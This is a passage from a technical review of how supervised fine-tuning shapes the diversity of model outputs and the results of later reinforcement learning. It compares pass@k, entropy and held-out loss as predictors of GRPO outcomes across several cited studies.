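Part of that distance comes from the measurement, because eight samples are too few to show the full entropy of a player that varies its moves. A uniform choice among seven moves has an entropy of 2.81 bits, but an estimate from eight samples averages about 2.16 bits. This underestimate cannot explain values near zero or differences between models given the same test.

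One set of models trained on a single optimal move for each position, and a second set trained on all the optimal moves. The two datasets had the same number of examples, so a position with three optimal moves appeared three times in each, with the same move repeated in the first and a different move each time in the second. Training on all the moves preserved considerably more variety at similar accuracy when the examples also included reasoning about each legal move. Without the reasoning, the model trained on all the moves was often less accurate.

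The one-move dataset always used the first optimal move on the program's list, so a model that fit it perfectly would play deterministically. Solutions from many different people would be less uniform and would probably narrow the model less. Sha and colleagues also did not run reinforcement learning after SFT. They did test a higher temperature, which restores little variety once one option has almost all the probability. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73 for the original model but only by 0.09 after SFT on single moves.

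### Longer fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Aphale and Liu extended the experiment to include reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two coding models on 5,000 programming problems, using one set of reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saved checkpoints between 1.0 and 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO, in groups of eight, and repeated everything with three random seeds. The smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, had these averages on 40 test problems.

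| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.660 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.655 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 0.187 | 0.700 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

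The longest fine-tuning produced the highest pass@1 before reinforcement learning but the lowest peak afterwards, 0.481 compared with 0.806 for a single epoch. Aphale and Liu give the full course of training for only one seed. In that seed, the 5.8-epoch model's pass@10 fell from 0.527 at step 50 to 0.176 at step 200, then recovered only to 0.331. The one-epoch model kept improving until step 250.

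The effect is smaller in the last column. Aphale and Liu measured the peaks during training with 20 attempts per problem, then ran a deeper evaluation with 128. In the deeper evaluation, the gap between the shortest and longest fine-tuning shrinks from 32.5 points to 4.4, the model fine-tuned for 1.9 epochs scores best, and every checkpoint has a lower pass@10 after GRPO than before. The number of attempts cannot explain so large a difference, because the estimator is unbiased with either 20 or 128. A peak is also usually higher than a final score, though the one-epoch model in the seed described above stayed within 5 per cent of its peak to the end. The model fine-tuned for 5.8 epochs scores lowest in both evaluations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

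Pass@k showed little narrowing beforehand. Pass@10 was highest for the model fine-tuned longest, and pass@64 fell only from 0.932 to 0.897. Entropy fell by almost half, but Aphale and Liu measured it only at the start of the response. It also does not reliably rank the checkpoints by performance, since the 3.8-epoch model had higher entropy than the 1.9-epoch model but did worse.

Aphale and Liu argue that the longest-trained model produced nearly identical attempts, so its groups of attempts stopped providing a training signal. A group with equal rewards does not push the model in any direction, so this explains a plateau better than a decline. They attribute the further decline to leftover momentum in the optimiser and to weight decay, which routinely shrinks the parameters, but they varied neither.

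Aphale and Liu tried two remedies, with one seed each. A penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the peak for both the one-epoch checkpoint (from 0.824 to 0.684) and the 5.8-epoch one (from 0.527 to 0.461). Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for every token in the vocabulary, tripled the 5.8-epoch checkpoint's pass@1 to 0.600, the highest in the study, but GRPO then reached a pass@10 of only 0.214, the lowest. Aphale and Liu argue that smoothing spreads probability over useless tokens instead of alternative solutions. That could plausibly explain the entropy, but it does not explain the rise in pass@1.

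DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B did not have this problem under the same procedure. Its pass@1 before GRPO rose from 0.351 after one epoch of fine-tuning to 0.413 after 5.8, and its peak pass@10 during GRPO was 0.861 at one epoch and between 0.881 and 0.891 at the longer durations. In the deeper evaluation, all its checkpoints improved slightly under GRPO. Its entropy stayed above the lowest Qwen value through 9.6 epochs of fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu note that its success rate was always at least four times the level at which most groups lose their signal. The comparison rules out a universal limit of one or two epochs, but it cannot establish that the success rate made the difference, because the two models also differ in size and family.

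### Reinforcement learning without SFT

If SFT narrows a model, one option is to skip it. Bansal and colleagues tested this by training a one-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saving many checkpoints along the way. From each checkpoint, they ran GRPO alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by GRPO on the same questions. The questions resembled either the grade-school word problems in GSM8K or the competition problems in MATH. SFT normally used one randomly chosen solution per question, but some runs used all the available solutions, about 23 per question on average.

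After only 4 billion tokens of pre-training, direct reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent. From 10 billion tokens on, it beat SFT on pass@1 and matched SFT followed by GRPO, although the model had never trained on the worked solutions. On pass@32, the three methods scored about the same.

The results for the earliest checkpoints depend on the random seed. *RL Excursions during Pretraining* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the project, explains that these results are the best of four seeds. At 4 billion tokens, an unfavourable seed had almost the same training reward as a favourable one, but its pass@1 barely improved and its pass@32 fell.

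Direct reinforcement learning did less well on MATH, where it improved on the pre-trained checkpoints but stayed behind SFT, with or without GRPO afterwards. Using a model four times as large did not close the gap. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pre-training helped much more, and direct reinforcement learning then matched SFT and came closer to SFT followed by GRPO. Sampling larger groups of answers per question did not make up for a weaker starting model. In a separate experiment on grade-school problems, groups of 5 and 64 led to similar final scores, even on questions that the model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts.

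The ranking of the methods changed with the number of solutions per question. With about 23 per question, SFT alone had higher pass@8 and pass@32 on GSM8K than either direct reinforcement learning or SFT followed by GRPO, which led only on pass@1. Bansal and colleagues consider that many good solutions unrealistic in most fields, but SFT gave the best coverage when the data were varied enough.

They also combined the two objectives. At each step, their algorithm computes one update from a batch of worked solutions and another from a batch of the model's own attempts, both starting from the same parameters, and applies the average. Each objective keeps its own optimiser state, so the size of one set of updates does not distort the scaling of the other. Among the methods that used one solution per question, this had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint. Scores on six general, non-mathematical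 tests stayed about the same, as they did with direct reinforcement learning, while SFT lowered them by 4 to 8 points. However, the combined method had a lower pass@1 than either direct reinforcement learning or SFT. That could be a good trade-off for a model that will go through more reinforcement learning, but the experiment did not include this further training.

### Does sharpening require prior SFT?

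Bansal and colleagues' most ambitious conclusion is that sharpening, a rise in pass@1 without a rise in pass@k, occurs only when reinforcement learning follows SFT, and that SFT is what constrains exploration. In their GSM8K runs, GRPO after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32, whereas GRPO without SFT raised both.

The results from Bansal and colleagues are only weak evidence that SFT prevented discoveries. Both routes expanded what the model solved compared with the pre-trained checkpoint, and they finished at about the same pass@32. In the route that included SFT, SFT raised pass@32 considerably and GRPO then lowered it slightly. This fits their proposed explanation that a model which has seen solutions to the training questions has less left to discover.

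The limit of 32 attempts also matters, because a problem that the pre-trained model solves on average once in 200 attempts will usually go unsolved at k = 32 but almost never at k = 1,024.

The prompts also differed. Bansal and colleagues put eight solved examples before each question for the pre-trained checkpoints and none for the trained models, and their GRPO reward included a small bonus for the right format. They took some care with the comparison, since eight examples worked best of the numbers they tried. But a checkpoint from early in pre-training may still fail to copy the format or to stop after its answer, and a gain from learning to do either would count as expansion.

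An experiment without any SFT shows how large that contribution can be. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used PPO to train the pre-trained model Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. At the start, fewer than 3 per cent of the model's responses had a valid format. Pass@256 rose from 0.228 to 0.596 in the first 50 steps, then fell to 0.385 by step 275. Over the same two intervals, pass@1 rose from 0.001 to 0.051 and then to 0.285. The run therefore looks like expansion over the first 50 steps and like sharpening between steps 50 and 275.

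Larger pre-trained models can sharpen from the outset. Zhou and Li tested two pre-trained Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning, with no SFT in between. On six mathematics tests, the 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 rose from 0.379 to 0.510, but its pass@64 rose only from 0.754 to 0.760. The 14-billion-parameter model's pass@64 was 0.774 before and after. Yue and colleagues also found sharpening in mathematics models that had no separate SFT stage.

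Models can also improve on both measures after SFT. In Zhou and Li's tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, which had already gone through SFT and preference training, rose from 0.508 to 0.613 on pass@1 and from 0.784 to 0.828 on pass@64 during reinforcement learning. SFT is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for sharpening, and the claim of Bansal and colleagues does not hold as a general rule. Their experiment does show that measuring from after SFT can miss gains in coverage that measuring from the pre-trained model would include. Pre-training on many worked solutions can have the same effect as SFT, which may be why models like Qwen2.5 sharpen without any SFT.

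### Fine-tuning data that widen the range of attempts

In other experiments, SFT made a model's attempts more varied without changing the loss function. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solve each programming problem five times in a row, showing it its earlier solutions and asking for a different one. They then removed the earlier solutions from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on all five, right or wrong, as if it had written each one independently. Pass@100 rose by 10.8 to 12.5 points on three programming tests, from 0.851 to 0.960 on one of them. But pass@1 fell by about two points on two of the tests and by more than six on the third.

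By comparison, fine-tuning on five solutions that the model had written independently changed pass@100 by +0.7, +1.8 and −3.4 points. Training on several solutions per problem therefore helps little if they are near copies of one another. The gain also appeared on problems that had contributed nothing to the training data, so the model had not just memorised more answers. Fithian and colleagues did not go on to reinforcement learning, where the lower pass@1 might matter.

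In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) chose two sets of correct puzzle solutions, equal in size, from the same pool. The solutions in one set varied in the kinds of steps they used and the order of those steps, while those in the other were similar. They fine-tuned a copy of OLMo 3's 7-billion-parameter model on each set, then gave both copies the same reinforcement learning. On types of puzzle left out of SFT, the copy trained on varied solutions had a pass@8 16.9 points higher. Over the whole test, it solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed and missed 53 that the other solved.

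Each version was a single run. The set of similar solutions was also narrower than a developer would normally collect, so careful selection would add less than 16.9 points to an ordinary dataset. Varied solutions also raised average pass@8 on mathematics tests by 3.4 to 6.2 points when a single model had written the whole pool, which makes it less likely that the benefit came from mixing in a better teacher.

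The direct evidence for the mechanism is weaker. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics problems from each of a related pair of fine-tuned models before reinforcement learning. The version with varied solutions had both successes and failures on 54.7 per cent of the problems, while the other did on 46.9 per cent. This difference is in the direction that the theory of informative groups predicts, but it amounts to five problems.

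Fine-tuning on only one solution per problem does not necessarily do harm if training is short. Zhou and Li fine-tuned the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs on Countdown puzzles with 1, 2, 4 or 8 solutions each. They then measured the share of all valid solutions to new puzzles that the model found in 320 attempts. It found 47 per cent after training with one solution per puzzle, 55 with two, 71 with four and 77 with eight. A model trained from the same starting point with a long run of GRPO found 27 per cent, though its pass@1 was higher. Pass@256 was 0.856 after fine-tuning on one solution per puzzle and 0.621 after GRPO.

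Countdown suits this kind of training because a program can list every solution in a uniform style. Where no such list exists, training on better solutions may help. In the same study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's reasoning had a pass@64 of 0.795 on the six mathematics tests, compared with 0.754 for the pre-trained Qwen2.5 model. Its first steps were also more varied. DeepSeek had started from a different, mathematics-oriented version of Qwen, so the fine-tuning may account for only some of the advantage.

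The harm from SFT therefore depends on how many passes the model makes over the data and on whether the data includes distinct solutions to the same problem. But variety at the start does not protect a model for long. When Zhou and Li ran 500 steps of GRPO from the checkpoint trained on four solutions per puzzle, entropy averaged only 0.085 over the last 100 steps, which they interpret as the same narrowing returning.

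## Predicting the result of reinforcement learning from the starting checkpoint

A developer with a dozen fine-tuned checkpoints can rarely run reinforcement learning from all of them. In the experiments of Kang and colleagues, a single run took up to five days on a machine with eight GPUs. Testing a checkpoint beforehand takes much less compute, so developers need a test score that predicts the final result. Most use pass@1. Kang and colleagues compared it with pass@64 and with the held-out loss, which is the loss on worked solutions that the model had not trained on.

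### Correlations between early scores and final results

The study covers models from three families, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and took more than a million GPU hours. Each model was first fine-tuned on long mathematical solutions written by other reasoning models, then trained with GRPO using groups of 16 responses. The final result is the average pass@1 on seven mathematics tests, ranging from grade-school word problems to competition questions.

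In one design, all the SFT examples came from the same source, and the checkpoints differed in how many examples they were trained on and for how many epochs. In the other, SFT always lasted one epoch, and the checkpoints differed in which examples were used: the shortest solutions, the longest, a random selection or a mixture. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the result predicted from each early measurement and the actual result. It is 1 if the prediction puts the checkpoints in the right order and 0 if the predicted order is unrelated to the actual one.

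| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and amount of data | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and amount of data | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@1 is informative, but it overestimated checkpoints trained for many epochs or on the shortest solutions. For the Mistral model, pass@1 kept rising for up to four epochs, while the result after GRPO stopped improving after two. The shortest solutions resemble what the model already writes, so training on them raises pass@1 quickly, but the models trained on them scored much lower after GRPO than the others. Some repetition did help, since in most of the experiments two epochs on half the examples gave a better final result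 than one epoch on all of them.

The correlations rest on fewer checkpoints than the size of the study suggests. The first design includes 16 Llama and 10 Mistral checkpoints. With only ten checkpoints, an observed correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a true correlation between about 0.3 and 0.95, so the Mistral comparison alone would not establish that pass@64 is better. The second design includes 17 Llama and 12 Mistral checkpoints, which Kang and colleagues sorted into three groups by amount of SFT before averaging the correlations within the groups. The Mistral groups have four checkpoints on average, and four checkpoints fall into exactly the predicted order by chance one time in 24. Pass@64 was the better predictor in all four comparisons, which is more convincing than any one of them alone.

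Each SFT recipe's final result is also the best of at least four GRPO runs. A developer who runs GRPO only once will probably see a weaker relation.

Predicting the final score is harder than predicting the order of the checkpoints. Kang and colleagues fitted a straight line to five checkpoints with known results and used it to predict the rest. They calculated R², the share of the variation in final scores that the predictions explained. In the first design, pass@64 gave an R² of 0.87 for Llama and 0.57 for Mistral, compared with 0.57 and 0.29 for pass@1. Held-out loss did about as well as pass@64 for Llama (0.88) and better for Mistral (0.79). In the second design, pass@64 gave 0.91 and 0.98.

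### Held-out loss and when to stop SFT

Held-out loss predicts the result well even though a model can lower its loss while losing coverage, as checkpoints C and D showed. Many of the differences in the first design probably came from overfitting, which harms both held-out loss and coverage. In the earlier hypothetical test with two methods, further training raises pass@1 from 0.40 to 0.55 but leaves the model with only a 1 per cent chance of choosing the right method on 45 per cent of the problems. Its loss on each of these is 4.6, so the average loss on the choice rises from 0.92 to 2.08.

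The table has no figures for held-out loss in the second design because the loss also depends on how closely the validation examples resemble the training data. Solutions in Kang and colleagues' datasets range from about 700 to about 8,000 tokens, and a model will tend to have a lower loss on solutions close in length to those it was trained on. If each model is tested on examples from its own dataset, the difference in loss may only show that one kind of text is more predictable. Pass@64 avoids this problem because every model attempts the same questions in its own way.

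Held-out loss can be used to compare datasets if they share a suitable validation set. In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-Training*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of mathematical solutions, ranging from 1,000 to 889,000 examples, and measured the loss on the same 199 held-out solutions. Datasets with a lower minimum loss had better projected results after reinforcement learning, with a correlation of −0.90. The training sets all contained solutions in a similar style, which made the comparison fairer than one between very different kinds of text.

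They also used the loss to decide when to stop SFT. From several points along each SFT run, they started reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO and fitted the curve

P(x) = P_start + (A − P_start) / (1 + (x/C)^(−B))

to the scores. Here x is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, P_start is the score at the beginning, C is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets the steepness. A is the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit, which Ding and colleagues call the ceiling.

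On the largest dataset, switching to reinforcement learning while the held-out loss was still falling gave a ceiling of 81.1 points. Using 15 times as much compute on SFT, which let the loss settle within 2 per cent of its minimum, raised the ceiling to 85.7. On small or easy datasets, the ceiling often peaked a little later, when the loss had risen to 2–10 per cent above its minimum. On a dataset of 102,000 easy examples, the ceiling fell rapidly once the loss was more than 10 per cent above its minimum.

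Ding and colleagues therefore recommend continuing SFT until the held-out loss levels off. Aphale and Liu found that long fine-tuning on 5,000 problems was harmful, but the two results are compatible because a model can learn far more from 889,000 examples before it overfits. The number of epochs or steps is a poor guide to when to stop without the dataset size.

A check on Llama3.2-3B shows that held-out loss predicts how well SFT works, but adds little evidence about which checkpoint gains most from reinforcement learning. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of −0.98 between minimum loss and the best score after reinforcement learning (the five rounded pairs of values in their table give about −0.95). However, reinforcement learning added only 0.9 to 3.0 points to any of these models, while their scores after SFT differed by up to 43 points depending on the dataset. Pass@1 after SFT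 ranked the five datasets in exactly the same order as the best score after reinforcement learning.

### Checkpoints with similar pass@1

Pass@1 and pass@k often rise together, so it is hard to tell from a correlation which one matters. Comparing checkpoints with about the same pass@1 but different pass@k is a more direct test. *Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) does this with robots. In its main experiments, models learned by imitating 200 demonstrations of a simulated task, such as threading or putting away a mug. Here, pass@k is the share of starting positions from which at least one of k attempts succeeds.

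Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k. For the threading task, Sun and colleagues ran 32 attempts from each of 500 starting positions. Late in training, the share of positions with no successes and the share with many successes both rose. The model was becoming more reliable where it already did well and losing its occasional successes where it did badly.

The formula for pass@k shows why the two scores respond differently. If the success rate from one position is q, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k, and a small change in q changes this by

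k(1 − q)^(k−1)

times as much. For k = 32, the factor is about 17 at q = 0.02 and practically zero at q = 0.5. Pass@32 therefore depends almost entirely on positions where the model rarely succeeds, whereas pass@1 gives every position the same weight.

Sun and colleagues then compared the final checkpoint of each run with an earlier one that had similar pass@1 but clearly higher pass@k. In one experiment, they kept the original model fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a second model to correct its actions. With the same number of practice attempts, the earlier checkpoint reached a higher success rate. When reinforcement learning changed the whole model, the earlier checkpoint did better on four of five tasks. It also did better when they retrained each model on its own successful attempts, with a pass@1 of 0.371 against 0.321 for threading and 0.558 against 0.502 for the mug task.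 A plausible reason is that the earlier checkpoint's successes came from more starting positions, which made the new training data more varied.

The earlier checkpoint had also overfitted less, which might help in ways that pass@k does not measure. Still, the comparison shows that pass@1 alone does not adequately describe a starting point, and the models and tasks it used were very unlike those in language research.

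The checkpoint with the higher pass@k did not always give the better result after reinforcement learning when pass@1 also differed. Sun and colleagues tried a much earlier checkpoint with even better coverage but a lower pass@1. It could fall behind in short runs of reinforcement learning, but on some tasks it overtook the others in longer runs. They conclude that large-k pass@k does not always predict how checkpoints will rank, because the ranking also depends on the task and the training budget.

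Repeating attempts from identical positions is impractical with a real robot, so Sun and colleagues looked for a substitute that needs only recorded demonstrations. At each recorded moment, the model proposes many actions, and its errors are the distances between these actions and the demonstrated one. The smaller errors indicate coverage, and the larger ones indicate reliability. They picked the checkpoint that best balanced the two. When they used only the best of k proposed actions, they picked checkpoints that were too early, because a task requires good actions at every step and a model that only occasionally proposes one will fail at some step.

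### When early scores do not predict the order

For some models, reinforcement learning removes most of the differences between checkpoints, leaving little to predict. Kang and colleagues found this with Qwen3-4B, a pre-trained model. Training on more SFT examples raised its pass@1 substantially but left the result after GRPO unchanged. More epochs on the same examples also raised pass@1 before GRPO, but lowered it afterwards. Only SFT on the longest solutions, alone or mixed with the shortest, clearly improved the final result. Most of the final scores were so close that Kang and colleagues left Qwen3 out of the correlations. The correlations above 0.9 therefore come from two models for which the choice of SFT mattered considerably.

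*PRIOR* (2026) reports a similar case with a model that can use tools to answer questions about images. Three fine-tuned versions scored 59.3, 47.4 and 43.5 per cent with tools before reinforcement learning, and 67.7, 67.7 and 66.2 per cent afterwards. Without tools, their initial ranking was reversed. The large initial gap with tools apparently reflected how well each version used them, which reinforcement learning could improve, rather than how many questions it could answer.

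*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) finds no significant correlation between pass@k after SFT and pass@k after GRPO at any k. Yet every kind of SFT in the experiment led to a better final result than GRPO alone. Even eight examples with corrupted reasoning, which taught only the form of a solution, raised the final accuracy from 35.0 to 69.3 per cent. If SFT mainly teaches a format, the score after SFT may not indicate how much the model will learn later. The finding does not rule out a correlation, since an experiment with a limited number of training configurations could easily miss a moderate one.

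Zhang and colleagues' experiment with different SFT objectives, in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, poses a more serious challenge to pass@k. They fine-tuned 19 models on logic puzzles and then gave them all the same GRPO training. One objective, TopLogP, applied the standard loss only to tokens whose probability was already above a threshold, so it mostly reinforced the model's existing predictions. Others concentrated on unlikely tokens or penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.

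The ranking changed considerably during GRPO. For a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, TopLogP gave the highest pass@1 before GRPO and the lowest afterwards, below standard SFT. Zhang and colleagues also tried pass@k at large k and majority voting, which takes the most common answer among many attempts, but neither always predicted the order after GRPO.

They attribute the changes to a mismatch between the solutions in the SFT data and those the model writes itself during reinforcement learning. Their method, PEAR, gives less weight to a token when the model would rarely produce the text that follows it in the data. PEAR gave the best results after GRPO, though not always before it. Most of the puzzle scores are multiples of 1.25 per cent, which suggests a test set of about 80 puzzles, so a difference of a few points, and with it a small change of rank, may be due to chance. Chance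 is a less likely explanation for a fall from first place to last.

The conflict with the high correlations in the table may arise because Kang and colleagues varied the data and the length of training but kept the usual SFT loss. A different loss can raise or lower the probability of whole classes of tokens, so two models with equal pass@k may respond very differently to the same updates.

The choice of k also matters. In the small coding model that Aphale and Liu studied, pass@1 before GRPO had a correlation of −0.75 with peak pass@10 during training. Pass@10 before GRPO was also misleading, and only pass@64 correlated positively with the peak. Aphale and Liu recommend screening checkpoints by entropy instead, though entropy also misranked some of their checkpoints.

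### Prediction and ceiling

A high correlation between initial pass@64 and final pass@1 means that checkpoints with higher pass@64 tend to finish higher, but not that pass@64 limits the result. Suppose three checkpoints have a pass@64 of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and finish with a pass@1 of 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60. The rank correlation is 1, and every model ends below its initial pass@64. If they finish at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85 instead, the correlation is still 1, but every model ends above it. A limit can also hold when a higher pass@64 does not predict a higher final score. Final scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 would all lie below the initial pass@64, but in the opposite order.

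To test for a ceiling, researchers have to sample many attempts at the same problems before and after training and look for problems that only the trained model solves. Correlations between average scores don't identify these problems. Kang and colleagues chose pass@64 based on the idea that GRPO turns pass@k into pass@1, but they note that researchers still disagree about whether it also finds new solutions. Their results fit either view, because a checkpoint with more initial successes gets more informative groups whether training makes those successes more frequent or builds new abilities on them.

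Pass@k before reinforcement learning can also correlate with the result because some checkpoints are better at everything. Bansal and colleagues found that pre-training checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had higher pass@k after it. The later checkpoints were trained on far more text, so almost any measure of ability would probably have shown the same trend. The robot experiments are more informative here because they hold pass@1 roughly constant.

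Ding and colleagues use "ceiling" in yet another sense, for an estimate of pass@1 after unlimited training with one particular recipe. This estimate could change with the reinforcement learning algorithm or the problems. It does not show which problems the starting model can solve in many attempts.

A predictor can stop working once developers start to optimise it. The correlations in the table come from ordinary SFT, which was not designed to raise pass@64. Methods such as TailSFT, which changes the SFT loss to preserve coverage, therefore need testing after reinforcement learning as well as before it.

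### Choosing a checkpoint

Pass@64 is the best-supported measurement for most choices between SFT checkpoints. Kang and colleagues estimated it from 256 attempts per problem at a temperature of 1.0, with the same prompt and sampling settings as in GRPO. Other developers should use the settings of their own GRPO runs. The test problems should resemble those the developer will use to judge the final model. It is also useful to measure pass@k on a sample of the reinforcement learning problems, with k equal to the training group size, to estimate how many groups are likely to contain a success.

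Drawing more attempts than k makes the estimate less noisy. With exactly 64 attempts, pass@64 counts each problem as either solved or unsolved. With 256, a problem with one success contributes 0.25 and one with four successes contributes 0.69. Using more problems also reduces the noise. At a pass@64 of 0.8, the standard error from the choice of problems can be as large as 1.8 points with 500 problems and 7.3 points with 30, the length of a typical competition test. Differences between checkpoints are somewhat more precise than this if all the checkpoints attempt the same problems.

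Making 256 attempts at each of 500 problems requires 128,000 solutions per checkpoint, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated in 250 steps of GRPO, so it makes sense to shorten the list of checkpoints first. Among checkpoints trained on the same data, Kang and colleagues suggest dropping any that have both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than others. Ding and colleagues' results suggest also dropping any whose loss is more than 10 per cent above the minimum. The model without SFT should stay on the list if it can produce answers that the checking program accepts, because for Qwen3 it was a better starting point than many of the fine-tuned checkpoints.

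Nobody has shown that 64 is the best k. If all the candidate checkpoints solve nearly every problem within 64 attempts, their pass@64 scores will be too similar to rank them, and the comparison needs harder problems. There is little reason to choose a k below the size of a training group.

Some decisions still require trial runs of reinforcement learning. Pass@64 is not enough if the leading candidates differ by less than the noise, or if they come from different SFT objectives, as in the puzzle experiment. It is also not enough if one candidate has a much higher pass@64 and another a much higher pass@1, since which one finishes higher may depend on how long training runs. In that case, the trial should run for about as long as the planned training, because the checkpoint that improves fastest at first may not finish highest.

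A developer also needs trial runs to predict the final score itself, for instance to decide whether more SFT is worthwhile. Kang and colleagues recommend running reinforcement learning from a few checkpoints and fitting a line to the results. When only the choice of SFT examples varied, a line fitted to three checkpoints predicted the other checkpoints' final scores from pass@64 with an average R² of 0.89 for Llama and 0.94 for Mistral. When the number of epochs and the amount of data varied, three checkpoints gave an average R² of 0.80 for Llama and 0.52 for Mistral, so a developer in that position would need more trial runs or a wide margin of error.

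## Training methods that preserve exploration

Developers can change the training to produce better checkpoints, rather than choosing among those that ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces. Bansal and colleagues merged SFT and reinforcement learning into one stage by averaging their updates. Other methods keep the two stages separate. Most change the SFT loss, but a few change only how reinforcement learning treats the model's attempts.

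### Dropping the examples that have improved most

TailSFT (Malladi et al., August 2026) stops training on solutions the model has already learned, because making them even more likely does not improve coverage.

Before training starts, TailSFT records the model's loss on every example, averaged over the tokens of the solution. At each step, it computes the current losses for a small batch and subtracts the recorded ones. It drops a set share of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen most, and takes an ordinary SFT step on the rest. If the loss on one example has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 and the loss on another from 0.4 to 0.25, TailSFT drops the first before the second because its loss has fallen more, even though its current loss is higher.

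The theoretical reason for comparing with the starting model is that it already contains information about which correct solutions are common. Malladi and colleagues analyse a simplified case with one problem, where the ideal model is the starting model with its wrong answers removed. They prove that training on each solution only until its probability reaches a suitable multiple of its initial value gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT or any fixed probability threshold. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right multiple, and the practical algorithm ranks examples within a batch instead of using a multiple.

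The first experiment used a small model that finds routes through graphs. Each graph had exactly eight valid routes, and the pre-training data showed all eight equally often. In fine-tuning, only one route per graph counted as correct, determined by a rule that is very hard to learn. The rule picked one kind of route for most graphs and the opposite kind for the rest. Standard SFT made the model concentrate on the more common kind. This gave the lowest loss and the highest pass@1, but further attempts helped little because the model rarely tried the other kind. With filtering, the model kept some probability on both kinds, so its pass@1 was lower and its pass@8 much higher. Two simpler filters, based only on the current loss, did slightly better than TailSFT here. TailSFT's comparison with the starting model added only noise, because every graph had the same room for improvement.

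The main experiments used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, fine-tuned on one mathematics dataset and three programming datasets. TailSFT had a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and test, and the median difference was about 3 points. The largest difference (41.0 per cent against 24.2) was on a test of predicting a program's output. Pass@1 on that test was also three times as high, so greater variety was probably not the only cause. Across all 18 combinations, pass@1 fell as often as it rose. TailSFT still did as well or better on most tests when Malladi and colleagues compared each method's best pass@16 checkpoint, so the gain does not come only from running standard SFT for too long.

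They then ran GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint. The table gives percentages, with standard SFT first and TailSFT second in each pair.

| SFT data | Test | Pass@16 before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, hardest level | 66.4 / 69.2 | 24.8 / 25.2 | 57.7 / 60.3 |
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 15.2 / 18.3 | 3.7 / 4.0 | 14.4 / 15.6 |
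| BigCode | MBPP+ | 74.7 / 78.8 | 53.0 / 51.4 | 69.6 / 73.5 |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 75.3 / 78.7 | 55.4 / 54.6 | 70.5 / 73.2 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 81.2 / 82.4 | 58.3 / 55.8 | 74.7 / 76.3 |

After GRPO, TailSFT had higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points, although its three coding checkpoints had lower pass@1 before GRPO. Among the coding datasets, a larger pass@16 lead before GRPO was associated with a larger pass@1 lead afterwards. These runs used groups of only four attempts. Larger groups would find more rare successes from either checkpoint, which might reduce TailSFT's advantage.

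Malladi and colleagues also propose a test for when TailSFT will help, which requires only the starting model and one standard SFT run. They take the problems that the starting model solves sometimes but not always (a pass@16 between 0.05 and 0.95) and convert each model's pass@1 on each problem into an expected pass@16, using f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^16. The coverage ratio is L/G, where L is the sum of the decreases in f from the starting model to the fine-tuned one, and G is the sum of the increases.

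Suppose SFT lowers the success rate on one problem from 0.10 to 0.02 and raises it on another from 0.15 to 0.60. Average pass@1 rises from 0.125 to 0.31. But pass@16 falls by 0.54 on the first problem and rises by only 0.07 on the second, so SFT loses about seven times as much coverage as it gains.

TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems in ten of the 11 settings with a ratio above 1 and left it essentially unchanged in the other. It also improved pass@16 in several settings with a lower ratio, so a low ratio is not a reason to avoid the method. Malladi and colleagues devised the ratio to explain these results and checked it against the same results. Since TailSFT helped in most settings, ten out of 11 is only modest evidence that the ratio predicts where the method helps.

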